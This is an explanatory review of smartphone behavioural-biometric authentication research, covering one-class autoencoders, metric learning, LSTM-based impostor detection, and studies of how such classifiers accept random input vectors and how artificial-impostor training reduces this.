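An autoencoder can reject unfamiliar people and recordings, but checking only for poor reconstruction misses some of them. Suppose that an owner's swipes have two features, distance and velocity, which are always roughly equal and lie between −1 and 1. The autoencoder compresses each pair to its average *c* and rebuilds it as (*c*, *c*). The owner's swipe (0.6, 0.7) becomes (0.65, 0.65), with a squared error of 0.005. A stranger's swipe (0.8, −0.4) becomes (0.2, 0.2), with an error of 0.72, so the phone rejects it.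 But the impossible swipe (10, 10) has no error at all, because the autoencoder has learned that the two features are equal and so reproduces any equal pair exactly, whatever its size.

The obvious fix is to check the compressed code as well as the reconstruction, since a code of 10 is far outside the owner's range. *Relative Attention-based One-Class Adversarial Autoencoder for Continuous Authentication of Smartphone Users* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that does this. Its input is half a second of readings, taken 100 times a second, from the accelerometer, the gyroscope and the magnetometer, which measures the surrounding magnetic field. Each sensor provides values for three axes and the overall magnitude, so a sample is a grid of 12 × 50 = 600 numbers, which the software scales to between 0 and 1.

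Training uses only the owner's samples. An encoder turns each sample, with some random noise added, into a code, and a decoder tries to rebuild the clean sample from that code. Two more networks, called discriminators, train alongside them:

- The latent discriminator learns to tell the owner's codes from random codes drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The encoder trains to defeat it, so the owner's codes come to fill that range evenly.
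- The sample discriminator learns to tell the owner's real samples from samples that the decoder has produced from random codes. The decoder trains to defeat it, so codes throughout the range come to decode into something like the owner's behaviour.

"Adversarial" in the system's name refers to this method of training networks against each other and doesn't mean that the system resists attack. Both discriminators are used only to improve the autoencoder, not to determine who is holding the phone.

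That decision comes from a probability score, *p*(*x*) = *p*∥ × *p*⊥. The first factor, *p*∥, measures how common the sample's code is among the owner's codes, with a correction for how much the decoder stretches the space around that code. The second factor, *p*⊥, covers the part of the sample that the decoder can't reproduce. It is large if the reconstruction error is typical of the owner and small if the error is unusual. The swipe (10, 10) has no reconstruction error, but that no longer guarantees acceptance, because its code makes *p*∥ tiny. The system accepts a sample if *p*(*x*) reaches a threshold. Hu and colleagues set this threshold at the point where the system first accepted more than 97% of genuine samples. The thresholds for three data collections were 4.022, 4.981 and 5.536, so the score can't be a probability. It is presumably a density, which can exceed 1, or some transformation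 of one.

The published design doesn't quite fit this theory. The formula for *p*⊥ assumes that the code has fewer numbers than the sample, but by the layer sizes in the paper, the encoder turns 600 numbers into 1,792, which makes the formula undefined. The software that produced the results must therefore differ from the description. A code larger than the sample also means that compression can't be what stops the network from copying every input, so the added noise and the discriminators must do that.

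### Strangers from the same collection and from others

Hu and colleagues used three public datasets. HMOG contains data from 100 people tapping and typing on a phone. They took data from 100 BrainRun participants, who tapped and swiped while playing games. IDNet contains data from 50 people who walked with the phone in their right front trouser pocket. For each owner, the researchers trained on a random 80% of that person's samples and tested on the rest, plus all the samples from everyone else in the same dataset.

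On HMOG, the system wrongly accepted 0.77% of impostor samples and wrongly rejected 1.39% of genuine ones. Its equal error rate was 1.05% on HMOG, 1.09% on BrainRun and 1.08% on IDNet. Training used no impostors, so every impostor in the tests was new to the system. This removes one of the flaws in earlier studies, but the random split remains a problem. The result also depended heavily on sample length, and the system accepted 55% of impostor samples when they lasted a quarter of a second.

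The discriminators helped, as the FAR on HMOG rose from 0.77% to 1.69% without them. Also removing the attention layers, which weigh each reading against its neighbours, raised it to 4.37%. The paper wrongly claims the best EER on all three collections. In a comparison from a later revision, another owner-only autoencoder has a lower EER on HMOG (0.68%) and BrainRun (0.94%).

The researchers then kept the HMOG owners but took the impostors from outside HMOG. The paper calls this a "random attack", although the inputs are other people's ordinary recordings, not random numbers.

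| Source of the impostors | FAR | FRR | EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMOG, the owners' own collection | 0.77% | 1.39% | 1.05% |
| BrainRun | 0.01% | 1.41% | 1.28% |
| IDNet | 0.01% | 1.35% | 1.23% |

The FAR in the cross-dataset tests is 77 times lower, but the EER is higher. This is possible because the two rates are measured at different thresholds. For BrainRun, lowering the threshold from the system's setting to the point of equal error reduces the FRR only from 1.41% to 1.28%, but raises the FAR from 0.01% to 1.28%. If Hu and colleagues calculated both figures consistently, more than 1% of the BrainRun samples score just below the system's threshold, in a range that contains very few of the owner's samples. The FAR of 0.01% would then depend heavily on the choice of threshold.

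### The person or the setting?

Impostors from BrainRun and IDNet had false acceptance rates (FARs) of 0.99% and 0.94% against owners from their own collections. Against HMOG owners, their FAR fell to about a hundredth of that. These were the same people, so it is unlikely that their behaviour was especially easy to tell from other people's. The most likely explanation is that the network was rejecting the setting in which they were recorded.

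A network could reject every IDNet recording by learning what a handheld phone's readings look like, without learning anything about the owner. Hu and colleagues did not test this, so it is an inference, but the settings differ greatly. A phone in a trouser pocket hangs at a different angle from one in the hand, and swings with the leg.

BrainRun's users presumably held their phones, so carrying a phone in a pocket can't explain that result, but other differences might. Playing a game moves a phone differently from typing on it, and the phones may have had different sensors. The magnetometer could also reveal where the recording took place, because steel and electrical equipment distort the magnetic field inside a building. Scaling the data to between 0 and 1 removes some of these clues, but how many depends on whether the software finds the minimum and maximum for each window, each person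 or the whole collection, which the paper doesn't specify.

A cross-dataset test is therefore a fair imitation of an attacker who downloads public recordings and feeds them to the classifier, although a sensible attacker would look for recordings made in a similar setting. It represents a thief poorly, because a thief would be holding the owner's phone and using its apps and sensors. For a thief, the 0.77% from within HMOG is much closer to the right figure, and even that may be too low. The paper's separate test of deliberate imitators, who used the owners' phones, measures a third kind of attack.

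A researcher could test whether the system is responding to the person or the setting by recording the owner in the impostors' setting, for example by having HMOG participants walk with the phone in a pocket. If the system rejected those recordings too, its rejection of the IDNet walkers would be weak evidence that it could recognise a person.

### Learning from pairs of walks

*A Framework for Behavioral Biometric Authentication using Deep Metric Learning* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) comes close to providing this comparison. It studies gait, so owners and attackers were at least doing the same thing. The software converts accelerometer readings into a spectrogram, an image of how much energy the movement has at each frequency over time. A convolutional network then turns each image into a point.

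The network trains on pairs of spectrograms. A positive pair contains two samples from the owner, and a negative pair contains one from the owner and one from somebody else. Two copies of the network with identical weights process the two samples, and the loss depends on the distance *D* between the resulting points. It is *D*² for a positive pair and max(0, *m* − *D*)² for a negative pair, where the margin *m* is 1.5. At a distance of 0.4, for example, a positive pair adds 0.16 to the loss and a negative pair adds 1.21. A negative pair that is already 2.0 apart adds nothing. (The full loss adds a second term, with a weight of 0.1, that treats the distance as a prediction of whether the samples match.)

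Negative pairs far outnumber positive ones. With 100 samples from the owner and 100 from each of 50 other people, there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 positive pairs and 100 × 5,000 = 500,000 negative ones. A phone can't hold them all in memory, so the software keeps a random 10,000 of the negative pairs, which also balances the two kinds. Although the loss comes from metric learning, each owner gets a separate model trained on samples from that owner and other people, much like a binary model.

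Judging by distance helps the phone reject inputs far from the training data. Once the network has become affine, increasing an input usually moves its point farther from the owner's points, so the phone rejects it. A system based on cosine similarity, such as the one for blowing sounds by Halim and colleagues, wouldn't gain this protection, because cosine similarity ignores how far away a point is. Even with distance, the protection is incomplete because the network reduces 1,386 numbers to 128, so any one affine function leaves at least 1,258 independent directions in which the input can change without moving the point.

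To authenticate a user, the software compares a new sample with several randomly chosen stored samples from the owner and averages the distances. A distance below about half the margin, or 0.75, counts as a match. The software can also combine successive samples in a sequential test, which keeps a running ratio of how well the evidence fits an impostor to how well it fits the owner. With both target error rates set to 1%, the software accepts the user when the ratio falls to about 0.01 and rejects them when it rises to 99. In between, it waits for another sample. If each sample multiplied the ratio by 0.35, the software would accept the user after the fifth. In practice, five or six rounds were usually enough.

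The owners came from three gait collections: McGill (20 people), IDNet (30 after the researchers removed people with too little data) and ZJU (136, also after removals). For the attack, Wang and colleagues used 1,684 spectrograms from the Osaka collection, which contains one-minute walks by 744 people. None of these walks were used in training. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

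| Owners' collection | Before fusion | Fused over 4 stored samples | Fused over 16 | Fused over 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGill | 0.05% | 0.003% | 0.000% | 0.000% |
| ZJU | 0.346% | 0.028% | 0.004% | 0.001% |
| IDNet | 2.36% | 2.18% | 1.682% | 1.024% |

The 32 samples are the owner's stored ones, so the attacker doesn't have to supply 32 recordings. Fusion nearly eliminates successful attacks on McGill and ZJU, which suggests an attacking walk there tends to resemble only one or two unusual samples from the owner. On IDNet, fusion only halves the rate of successful attacks. The successful walks there probably lie near most of the owner's samples, so further averaging can't help much. IDNet's participants wore different clothes and used different phones, so their models may have had to accept a wider range of walks.

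At 1.024% per attempt, an attacker who submitted five Osaka walks at random to IDNet could have up to a 5% chance of getting in. The paper's claim that limiting the number of attempts would easily reduce the success rate to zero is therefore too optimistic for IDNet. The abstract's figure of 99% robustness against "brute-force" attacks also refers to these recordings of real people, and the paper didn't test random numbers.

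### When the network rejects the owner too

McGill recorded its participants on two different days, and ZJU recorded them in sessions months apart. Wang and colleagues trained each model on an owner's first session and tested it on the second. The owners' acceptance rates were very low:

| Collection | Owner's later session accepted | Osaka walks accepted, before fusion |
|---|---|---|
| McGill | 16.3% | 0.05% |
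| ZJU | 1.1% | 0.346% |

The two columns come from separate experiments and may not count acceptances in quite the same way, but the comparison is still useful. The McGill models accepted the owner in new conditions over 300 times as often as they accepted a stranger, so they had clearly learned something about the person. The ZJU models accepted the owner only about three times as often. Their low success rate for attackers mostly reflects the fact that they accepted hardly anything from outside the original session. (ZJU's recordings came from sensors worn on the body, with low sampling rates, and may not represent phones well.)

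Wang and colleagues present this experiment as a reason for retraining on the phone. After they fine-tuned the models on 20% of the new data, the average acceptance rate for the owner rose to 92.4% on McGill and 77.6% on ZJU. They don't report repeating the Osaka attack on the fine-tuned models. A model that accepts a wider range of the owner's walks might also accept more strangers, so the low attack rates measured before fine-tuning may not hold for the models with these higher acceptance rates.

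Their experiments also included a one-class support vector machine trained only on the owner's samples, using features from a network trained to tell people apart. It rejected 80% to 90% of outsiders, but also so many of the owner's samples that its overall accuracy was only slightly better than guessing.

### Predicting the owner's next movement

Another way to learn from the owner's data alone is to train a recurrent network to predict the next sensor reading from the previous ones. *Smartphone Impostor Detection with Behavioral Data Privacy and Minimalist Hardware Support* trains an LSTM this way on the owner's accelerometer and gyroscope readings. The network should predict the owner's movements better than anybody else's, so large prediction errors suggest an impostor.

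The simplest rule is to reject input when the average prediction error exceeds a limit, but this ignores how the errors are spread. A stranger's errors can have the same average as the owner's but consist of many small ones and a few very large ones. The rule also fails for input that is too easy to predict. A phone lying on a table gives nearly constant readings, so the errors would probably be tiny and the rule would accept the readings.

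The system therefore compares whole distributions of errors. For any error size, it can calculate the share of new errors that are smaller and the share of the owner's reference errors that are smaller. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between these two shares. If 50% of the owner's errors are below 0.1 but only 20% of the new ones are, the gap is at least 0.30. With 64 errors on each side and a 10% significance level, the limit is about 0.22, so this comparison counts towards rejection. The system makes 20 such comparisons with different reference sets and rejects the sample if more than half exceed the limit. Unusually small errors also produce a gap, which should help the system reject data from the phone on the table, although the paper doesn't test that case.

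In the tests, 30 people walked with a phone at the waist. Owners and impostors did the same activity with the phone in the same place, so the results avoid the confounds that arise when their data come from different collections. The recurrent networks had 200 hidden units. The table converts the paper's figures to false acceptance rates (FAR) and false rejection rates (FRR).

| Method | Data per decision | FAR | FRR |
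|---|---|---|---|
| One-class support vector machine | 1.28 s | 25.8% | 35.8% |
| LSTM, average error | 1.28 s | 30.4% | 21.5% |
| LSTM, error distributions | 1.28 s | 15.0% | 10.7% |
| LSTM, error distributions | 4 s | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| Binary network, also trained on other people | 1.28 s | 4.3% | 1.5% |

Comparing distributions halved both error rates at 1.28 seconds. Training a binary network on other people's data as well as the owner's reduced them much further, but 24 of the 29 impostors for each owner belonged to the pool that supplied its negative samples. Part of its advantage over the owner-only networks may therefore come from training on some of the same people it was tested against.

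These error rates are much higher than the 0.77% FAR and 1.39% FRR that Hu and colleagues reported on HMOG with only half a second of data. Their autoencoder may be better, but it also used magnetometer data and different recordings. Hu and colleagues re-implemented twelve other methods, but not the recurrent system. They did include Wang and colleagues' metric-learning framework, which had an EER of 4.13% on HMOG, compared with 1.05% for the autoencoder. Even that comparison is only suggestive, because researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the ones they re-implement.

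### Tests on people held out of training

A network that compares pairs of samples could in principle work for people absent from its training data, but this has to be tested on such people. Qiao, Zhai and Wang (2025), in *Contrastive Learning for Continuous Touch-Based Authentication*, trained a network to decide whether two touch gestures come from the same person. It was right for 97.7% to 99.1% of test pairs, depending on the dataset. The paper describes this as good generalisation across users, but never states that the people in the test were absent from training. If the researchers split the gestures or the pairs at random, the network could have trained on every person in the test. The design also loses the advantage of judging by distance, because it joins the points representing the two gestures into one long list of numbers and passes the list to an ordinary classification layer,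 which can again become confident far from its training data.

*BioMoTouch* (2026) uses a shared feature extractor and a separate one-class classifier for each owner. The extractor is trained once on a group of people and then turns each screen press into a vector of 320 numbers, including presses by people outside that group. Each classifier is trained only on its owner's vectors. It receives only the vector for each press, so if the extractor turns an unfamiliar kind of press into a vector like the owner's, no boundary around the owner's vectors can exclude it.

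The keystroke study by Parkinson and colleagues provides clearer evidence, although its data probably didn't come from phones. Its metric-learning transformer had an EER of 14.6% at best on people absent from training. Everyone typed the same passwords, so the network was less likely to score well by recognising differences in the task.

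## Why do these classifiers accept random numbers?

These classifiers accept random numbers because they are trained only on examples of people's behaviour, and almost every random vector falls outside the part of the feature space where those examples lie. Training does not correct the classifier's decisions there, so whether it accepts such a vector is a by-product of how it learned to separate the user from other people. In *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*, Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020) found that their neural networks accepted, on average, 20% of random vectors when trained on phone motion and 30% when trained on swipes.

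### An attacker who knows only the size of the input

The attacker in this study submits feature vectors directly to the classifier, without swiping the screen or walking with the phone, and the classifier returns only "accept" or "reject". The attacker knows the username of the person they want to impersonate, how many numbers the vector contains and the range of each number, which here is always 0 to 1. They don't need to know which signal the system measures, which classifier it uses or how anybody behaves. In a random-vector attack, they draw every number uniformly from its range, submit the result, and try again if the classifier rejects it.

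The attack would be much easier if the attacker saw a score instead of only a yes-or-no answer. The attacker could then change one number at a time and keep each change that raised the score, a method called hill climbing. A yes-or-no rejection gives almost no help in choosing the next vector.

A designer might reasonably have a phone send feature vectors to a server, because they are much smaller than the raw recordings and reveal less about the user. Raw sensor readings can be used to track people. If the interface that receives the vectors is badly configured, an attacker can submit their own. Other systems accept only raw readings and compute the features themselves, but Zhao and colleagues point out that an attacker could still feed them invented touches, using either an Android developer tool that replays scripted input or a replacement touchscreen with a compromised chip.

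### How a classifier with no errors can accept half of all inputs

If every feature ranges from 0 to 1, the possible vectors fill a cube with one dimension per feature and a volume of 1. The part of this cube that the classifier accepts is called the acceptance region (AR). Its volume therefore equals the probability that a uniformly random vector passes.

Suppose there is only one feature. All the user's samples lie below 0.5, everybody else's lie above it, and the classifier accepts anything below 0.5. It never rejects the user or accepts another person, so both error rates are zero, but it accepts half of all random numbers. The same thing can happen with any number of features. If the first feature separates the user from everyone else at 0.5, a classifier can ignore the other features and still make no mistakes, and its AR is again 50%.

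In that example, the user's own samples also cover half the range. If they instead lay between 0.1 and 0.2, and everyone else's between 0.8 and 0.9, any boundary from 0.2 to 0.8 would give zero errors. The AR could then be anything from 20% to 80% with no difference in the error rates.

With more features, the user's samples fill a much smaller share of the cube. If they cover a share *c* of each feature's range, they fit in a box with a volume of *c*ⁿ, where *n* is the number of features. Zhao and colleagues used 27 features for touch. At *c* = 0.5, the box would have a volume of 0.5²⁷, or about one part in 134 million. Real users varied more, and their boxes had an average volume of less than 1.289 × 10⁻⁴, which corresponds to covering about 72% of each feature's range. A random vector would still land in such a box less than once in 7,700 tries.

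Random vectors would be almost useless if the classifier accepted only that box, but training doesn't penalise the network for accepting vectors in regions without training samples, which make up most of the cube. The training loss depends only on the network's outputs for the training samples. If a quarter of each feature's range were empty, a random vector would avoid all 27 empty stretches with a probability of 0.75²⁷, or about 0.04%, so nearly every random vector would have at least one value unlike any in the training data.

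A simple classifier shows how large the resulting acceptance region can be. Suppose that the user's 27 features are all near 0.35 and everybody else's are near 0.25. The classifier accepts a swipe if the average of its features is above 0.30, which separates the user from everybody else perfectly. But the average of 27 random numbers is usually close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.056, so the classifier accepts 99.98% of random vectors. If the user's features were near 0.25 and everybody else's near 0.35, the classifier would accept averages below 0.30. It would have the same error rates against other people, but would accept only about 0.02% of random vectors.

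Real swipes could easily crowd together at one end of the scale like this. The researchers scaled each feature so that its lowest value in the whole dataset became 0 and its highest became 1, so one unusually slow swipe could push all the ordinary durations close to 0. The AR therefore depends on the scale as well as the classifier. An outlier that stretches the range adds empty space to the cube, and the classifier may accept all or none of it.

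### A million random vectors for each user

The shape of a network's acceptance region is usually too complicated to calculate, so Zhao and colleagues estimated its volume by sampling. They used four kinds of data. The two behavioural ones were:

- Motion data from 30 people, with about 343 samples per person. Each sample had 562 features. The paper calls this dataset "gait", although the activities included sitting and lying down.
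- Swipes from 35 people who borrowed phones and used them freely over a long period. Each person made about 3,700 swipes on average, though the number varied greatly.

The other two were faces and voices, which are useful mainly for comparison.

For each user, the researchers trained a binary model on 70% of the data, with equal numbers of samples from the user and from everybody else. They used the remaining 30% to measure the false acceptance rate (FAR) and false rejection rate (FRR), and chose the threshold at which the two were closest. The model then classified one million random vectors, and the share it accepted was the estimated AR. With that many vectors, the sampling error in one model's estimate would typically be no more than 0.05 percentage points. The researchers repeated the experiment 50 times and averaged the results.

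| Classifier | Motion FAR | Motion AR | Touch FAR | Touch AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 16.0% | 24% | 32.5% | 49% |
| Radial support vector machine | 14.0% | 18% | 26.5% | 41% |
| Random forest | 9.0% | 3% | 21.0% | 23% |
| Neural network | 21.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 30% |

A linear support vector machine can draw only a flat boundary, while a radial one can draw a curved boundary. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, in this case 100.

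The average AR was higher than the FAR for both support vector machines on both signals, and for the random forest on touch. For the neural network, the AR was slightly lower than the FAR on both signals, so the study is weak evidence that a neural network accepts random numbers more often than other people's behaviour. But the network's AR on touch was 30%, over 2,300 times the average volume of the box that contained a user's own swipes, so nearly all of its acceptance region lay outside that box.

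The study is best known for finding that random inputs had a 78% success rate against a random forest trained on faces, even though the system's equal error rate (EER) was only 3%. On the same faces, the radial support vector machine accepted 1% of random vectors and the neural network accepted 10%. The size of the AR therefore depends on how the type of classifier labels empty parts of the feature space, not on the data alone.

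### Vulnerable users and stricter thresholds

Some users can have very little protection even if the average AR does not show it. In the motion data, some users had an AR close to 100% with an FAR of about 20%. The neural network's average AR was close to its average FAR, but some users had a much higher AR. In the touch data, more than half of the users had an AR above their FAR, and some had an AR above 50% with an FAR of only about 20%. A user's error rates against other people therefore do not reliably indicate how likely that user's model is to accept random numbers.

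Raising the threshold lowers the FAR but may do little against random numbers. On touch data, the average AR of the neural network and both support vector machines hardly changed as the threshold rose. On motion data, their average AR fell but stayed well above zero, even at thresholds strict enough to reject almost all of the user's own samples.

Raising the threshold of the classifier that averages 27 features from 0.30 to 0.36 puts it just above the user's typical value of 0.35. If each feature varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the classifier now rejects about 85% of the user's swipes. But it still accepts 99.4% of random vectors, because their averages are around 0.5, well above the new threshold. Neural networks can behave in the same way, since their scores often become more extreme far from the training data. A random vector might then score 0.999 while the user's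 own swipes score between 0.6 and 0.95.

Random forests were the exception. Each tree trains on a different part of the data, so the trees' votes tend to split in empty space. A random vector might get 60 of the 100 votes while the user's samples get 90, and a threshold between the two would stop most random vectors. In Zhao and colleagues' presentation slides, the AR of the random forest on faces falls to zero when the threshold is high enough. Its 78% AR is therefore partly a result of setting the threshold at the EER. An operator could reduce it by raising the threshold, which would cause more false rejections, but this would not have worked for the neural network on touch.

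### How many tries would an attacker need?

If a user's model has an AR of *a*, each random vector has a probability *a* of passing. The attempts are independent because the attacker draws each vector separately, whereas repeated swipes by the same stranger probably are not. The attacker needs an average of 1/*a* attempts to pass once, and the probability of passing at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *a*)ᵏ.

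At an AR of 30%, success takes 1/0.30 ≈ 3.3 attempts on average, and the chance of success within five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%. The table compares this with some of the study's other averages and with guessing a random four-digit PIN.

| Target | Chance per attempt | Average attempts | Chance within five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, faces | 78% | 1.3 | over 99.9% |
| Linear support vector machine, touch | 49% | 2.0 | 97% |
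| Neural network, touch | 30% | 3.3 | 83% |
| Neural network, motion | 20% | 5 | 67% |
| Random forest, motion | 3% | 33 | 14% |
| Four-digit PIN | 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.05% |

(The PIN row assumes that the attacker doesn't remember earlier guesses, which makes almost no difference within five attempts.)

These figures apply to a user whose own AR equals the average. If users differ, the attacker's chance against a randomly chosen user is lower. For example, if half the users have an AR of 55% and the other half 5%, the average is still 30%, but the attacker's chances of success within five attempts are 98% and 23%, which average only 60%. An attacker who can try several usernames would gain from these differences, because a few attempts on each account would be enough to find the weak ones.

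A limit on attempts helps only if the AR is already low. An attacker usually gets past the touch network within five attempts. A five-attempt limit would keep the attacker's chance of success to 1% if the AR were about 0.2%. Without a limit, a program submitting 100 vectors a second would get in after about five seconds on average at that AR.

Behavioural systems also have difficulty enforcing a strict limit. *GANTouch* (Agrawal, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2022) describes continuous systems that lock the user out after a certain number of consecutive alarms, with a lower number where security matters more. If the touch network locked the phone after three rejections in a row, an attacker with a 30% chance per vector would have a 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% chance of at least one acceptance before the lock. At the same threshold, the network would reject 32.5% of the user's own swipes. If those rejections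 were independent, it would lock the user out about once every 42 swipes, and the user would then need another way in. *Evaluating a Bimodal User Verification Robustness Against Synthetic Data Attacks* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) notes that Android falls back on a PIN or pattern when a biometric check fails. On a phone that did this, locking would force the attacker to guess the PIN, and random vectors would not help with that.

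Agrawal and colleagues argue that continuous authentication can tolerate fairly high error rates because an attacker has to pass many checks. If the attacker passes the initial login with probability *p* and each later check with probability *q*, the chance of passing the login and *n* later checks is *p* × *q*ⁿ. With *q* = 0.30, only about six in a million attackers who got past the login would pass ten checks. But this assumes that the attacker submits a new random vector each time. An attacker who learns that a vector was accepted can send it again, and *q* becomes 1 because the classifier gives the same answer for the same input. The system could reject exact copies, but the attacker could change each number slightly, and the new vector would probably still be inside the acceptance region.

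### Random swipes instead of random features

If the system computes the features itself, the attacker has to invent a raw recording. Feature extraction may map all such recordings to a small part of the cube, in which case the AR would be a poor measure of the risk. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured the raw acceptance rate (RAR), the share of randomly generated raw inputs that the classifier accepts after feature extraction.

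The random touch data consisted of 100,000 recordings, each lasting between half a second and two seconds and containing between 30 and 200 readings. Drawing every reading independently would have made the finger jump all over the screen, so a random process generated each value based on the one before it. The values were scaled to realistic limits, such as the screen's width in pixels, and features were then extracted as they would be for a real swipe.

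| Classifier | AR, random feature vectors | RAR, random raw swipes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 49% | 45% |
| Radial support vector machine | 41% | 40% |
| Random forest | 23% | 18% |
| Neural network | 30% | 32% |

The classifiers accepted random recordings about as often as random vectors, although the recordings' features didn't cover the whole acceptance region. These features fitted in a box with a volume of less than 2.609 × 10⁻⁶, about a fiftieth of the researchers' limit for an average user's box. According to Zhao and colleagues, this region also didn't coincide with any user's region. The most likely explanation is again that the training data contained nothing like these recordings, so the classifier never learned to reject them.

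The raw test is more relevant to phones because feature extraction often happens on the device, where an attacker cannot easily reach it. A small AR does not guarantee safety against raw inputs. On faces, the radial support vector machine accepted only 1% of random feature vectors but 9% of images made of random pixels, so a developer who exposes only the raw interface should measure the RAR separately.

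### Who ends up with a large acceptance region?

The real datasets differ in too many ways to show what makes some users more vulnerable, so Zhao and colleagues also created artificial ones with 50 users and 50 features. Each user's values for a feature followed a normal distribution.

In one experiment, 49 users had a standard deviation of 0.2 for every feature, while the researchers varied the remaining user's from 0.05 to 0.35. With all four types of classifier, this user's error rates rose only slightly as they became more variable, but their AR rose towards 100%. The averages over all 50 users barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem.

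The researchers then kept that user's standard deviation at 0.2 and varied the other users'. When the others were more consistent than this user, the user's AR was high even though the classifier made hardly any errors. As the others became more variable, the user's AR fell.

These classifiers accept random numbers because they in effect learn what other people's samples look like and treat everything else as the user. Suppose there is only one feature, and everybody else's values lie between 0.45 and 0.55, while the user's are spread from 0 to 1. The simplest good rule is to reject values between 0.45 and 0.55 and accept everything else, which gives an AR of 90%. This rule also rejects about a tenth of the user's samples, but with 50 features these false rejections almost disappear, because the user's 50 values will rarely all fall in the same range as everybody else's. When other people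 vary more, their samples spread over more of the cube, so the classifier has to reject more of it.

People who use their phones in many different ways may therefore be the most vulnerable. The synthetic data can't show how large this effect is in practice, since real features aren't independent and normally distributed. But the data does suggest a risk in the common advice to enrol users under varied conditions. Varied samples help the system recognise the user later, but they may also enlarge the acceptance region unless the other people's samples are equally varied.

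Increasing the number of synthetic users in the training data from 25 to 150 did little to help: the AR fell slightly and the FAR rose slightly. However, the researchers kept the number of samples from other people equal to the number from the user, so each additional person supplied only a few. A larger negative class might have reduced the AR further. The slides by Zhao and colleagues list unbalanced training data as an open question. The 2020 paper also tested adding artificial noise to the negative class, a defence aimed directly at the empty space.

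### Would a distance-based classifier do better?

Earlier researchers had argued that random inputs would almost never fool a classifier that measures the distance to a stored template. Zhao and colleagues tested a simple classifier of this kind on synthetic data with 50 users and 50 features. It averages the user's training samples into a template and accepts a new sample if its cosine similarity to the template is high enough. Its AR was near zero, but its EER was higher than those of the support vector machines and the random forest on the same data.

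Suppose the template has a value of 0.2 for every feature, and the user's samples vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.03. A genuine sample then has a cosine similarity of about 0.99 to the template. A random vector has a similarity of only about 0.87 because its values are uneven, and with 50 features it has practically no chance of reaching 0.98. Scaling the vector wouldn't help, since that leaves its direction unchanged. The higher error rate of cosine similarity also makes sense, because it gives every feature a fixed role, while a trained classifier can learn which features distinguish this user from other people.

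This result may not apply to metric-learning networks, because the network could map a random vector to a point close to the user's. Zhao and colleagues didn't test such networks or one-class models, though they expected one-class models to have a small AR if they work similarly to distance-based classifiers. The cross-dataset tests by Hu and Wang and their colleagues used recordings of real people, so they don't show whether the networks would accept random vectors.

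### How much do the results depend on the test?

The motion results are harder to apply to a real phone than those from the other behavioural set, because participants wore the phone at the waist and the data mixes walking with climbing stairs, sitting and lying down. The researchers gave the classifier the activity as an extra feature. Mixing activities makes the user's samples more variable, which should increase the AR, but it also makes everyone else's more variable, which should reduce it. A model trained only on walking could therefore have a higher or lower AR.

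The touch results come from single swipes, which explains much of the high EER. But the researchers included every test impostor's data in the training set, which makes the FAR lower than it would be against unseen impostors. They argue that this probably also reduced the AR, because it added variety to the negative class. If so, comparing the FAR with the AR is still fairly safe, but both could be higher in real use.

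The random touch vectors also contain values that never occur in real data. Four of the 27 features indicate the direction of the swipe and are always 0 or 1, but a random vector might have 0.37 in one of these places. A simple check for this could reject every random vector in the test without any change to the classifier, and an attacker would then need to know which entries had to be whole numbers. More elaborate checks could test whether the distance, duration and velocity agree. These checks wouldn't stop random raw swipes, because the system computes their features itself and the features are therefore consistent. The neural network accepted 32% of those swipes.

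The biggest assumption behind a random-input attack is that the attacker can send data directly to the classifier. Software that can do this on the phone might also be able to record and replay the user's real swipes, which would probably work better than guessing. Random inputs are most useful to an attacker who can reach the classifier but has no data, such as someone who has found an exposed server and knows a username. Halim and colleagues include injected data in their system's threat model, although they consider data generated by an AI model rather than by a uniform random generator.

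Later researchers have repeated the test. *iCTGAN* (2022) applied it to three collections of accelerometer-based gait data, using both ordinary systems and ones trained with added noise to resist random inputs. Agrawal and colleagues tested touch with 117 users and four types of classifier, including a multilayer perceptron, which is a basic neural network. Each decision used five consecutive swipes, which helps answer the objection that the original touch results came from single swipes. They submitted 10,000 random vectors to each model. Depending on the classifier, the models accepted 7% to 12% of other people's samples and rejected less than 5% of the user's own, which made them much more accurate than the touch classifiers of 2020. They still accepted 9% to 27% of the random vectors.

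They also tried real swipes from three other datasets, and the models accepted these more often than swipes from the dataset they were trained on. Hu and colleagues found the opposite with their one-class autoencoder, which accepted far fewer outsiders. This difference fits the empty-space explanation, since a one-class model should reject whatever is unlike the user. But the two studies used different signals and datasets, so the type of model may not be the only reason.

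No repeat of the random-vector test on a behavioural neural network appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. In the closest recent work, Gupta and colleagues tried four synthetic-data attacks on a system that recognises people by their faces and how they pick up the phone. But that system makes its final decision with a local outlier factor model, not a neural network. The model accepts a sample if the data around it are about as dense as the data around its nearest neighbours. *BioMoTouch* reports false acceptance rates below 0.90% against artificial replicas, imitators and "puppet" attacks, but gives no rate for random numbers.

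## Does training on artificial impostors stop random inputs?

Training on artificial impostors stops most random inputs that resemble the artificial samples, but other kinds of random input can still get through. A network accepts random vectors because most of the feature space contains no training data, so a developer can put artificial samples there and label them as impostors. When Zhao and colleagues did this with random noise, the share of random vectors that their neural networks accepted fell to about zero. But the touch network still accepted 26% of random raw swipes until they added samples of those too.

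### Noise that avoids the user

In this defence, a third of the training set comes from the user, a third comes from other people, and a third is noise labelled as impostor. To create each noise vector, the software draws a number for each feature from a beta distribution, which covers the values from 0 to 1. Zhao and colleagues set the distribution's two shape parameters to α = |0.5 − μ| + 0.5 and β = 0.5, where μ is the user's average for that feature. If μ is above 0.5, the software subtracts the number from 1, which mirrors the distribution.

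For example, if μ = 0.2, then α = 0.8, and the noise has a mean of α/(α + β) = 0.8/1.3 ≈ 0.615. If μ = 0.8, α is again 0.8, but mirroring moves the mean to 0.385. In both cases, the noise lies mostly on the opposite side of the range from the user.

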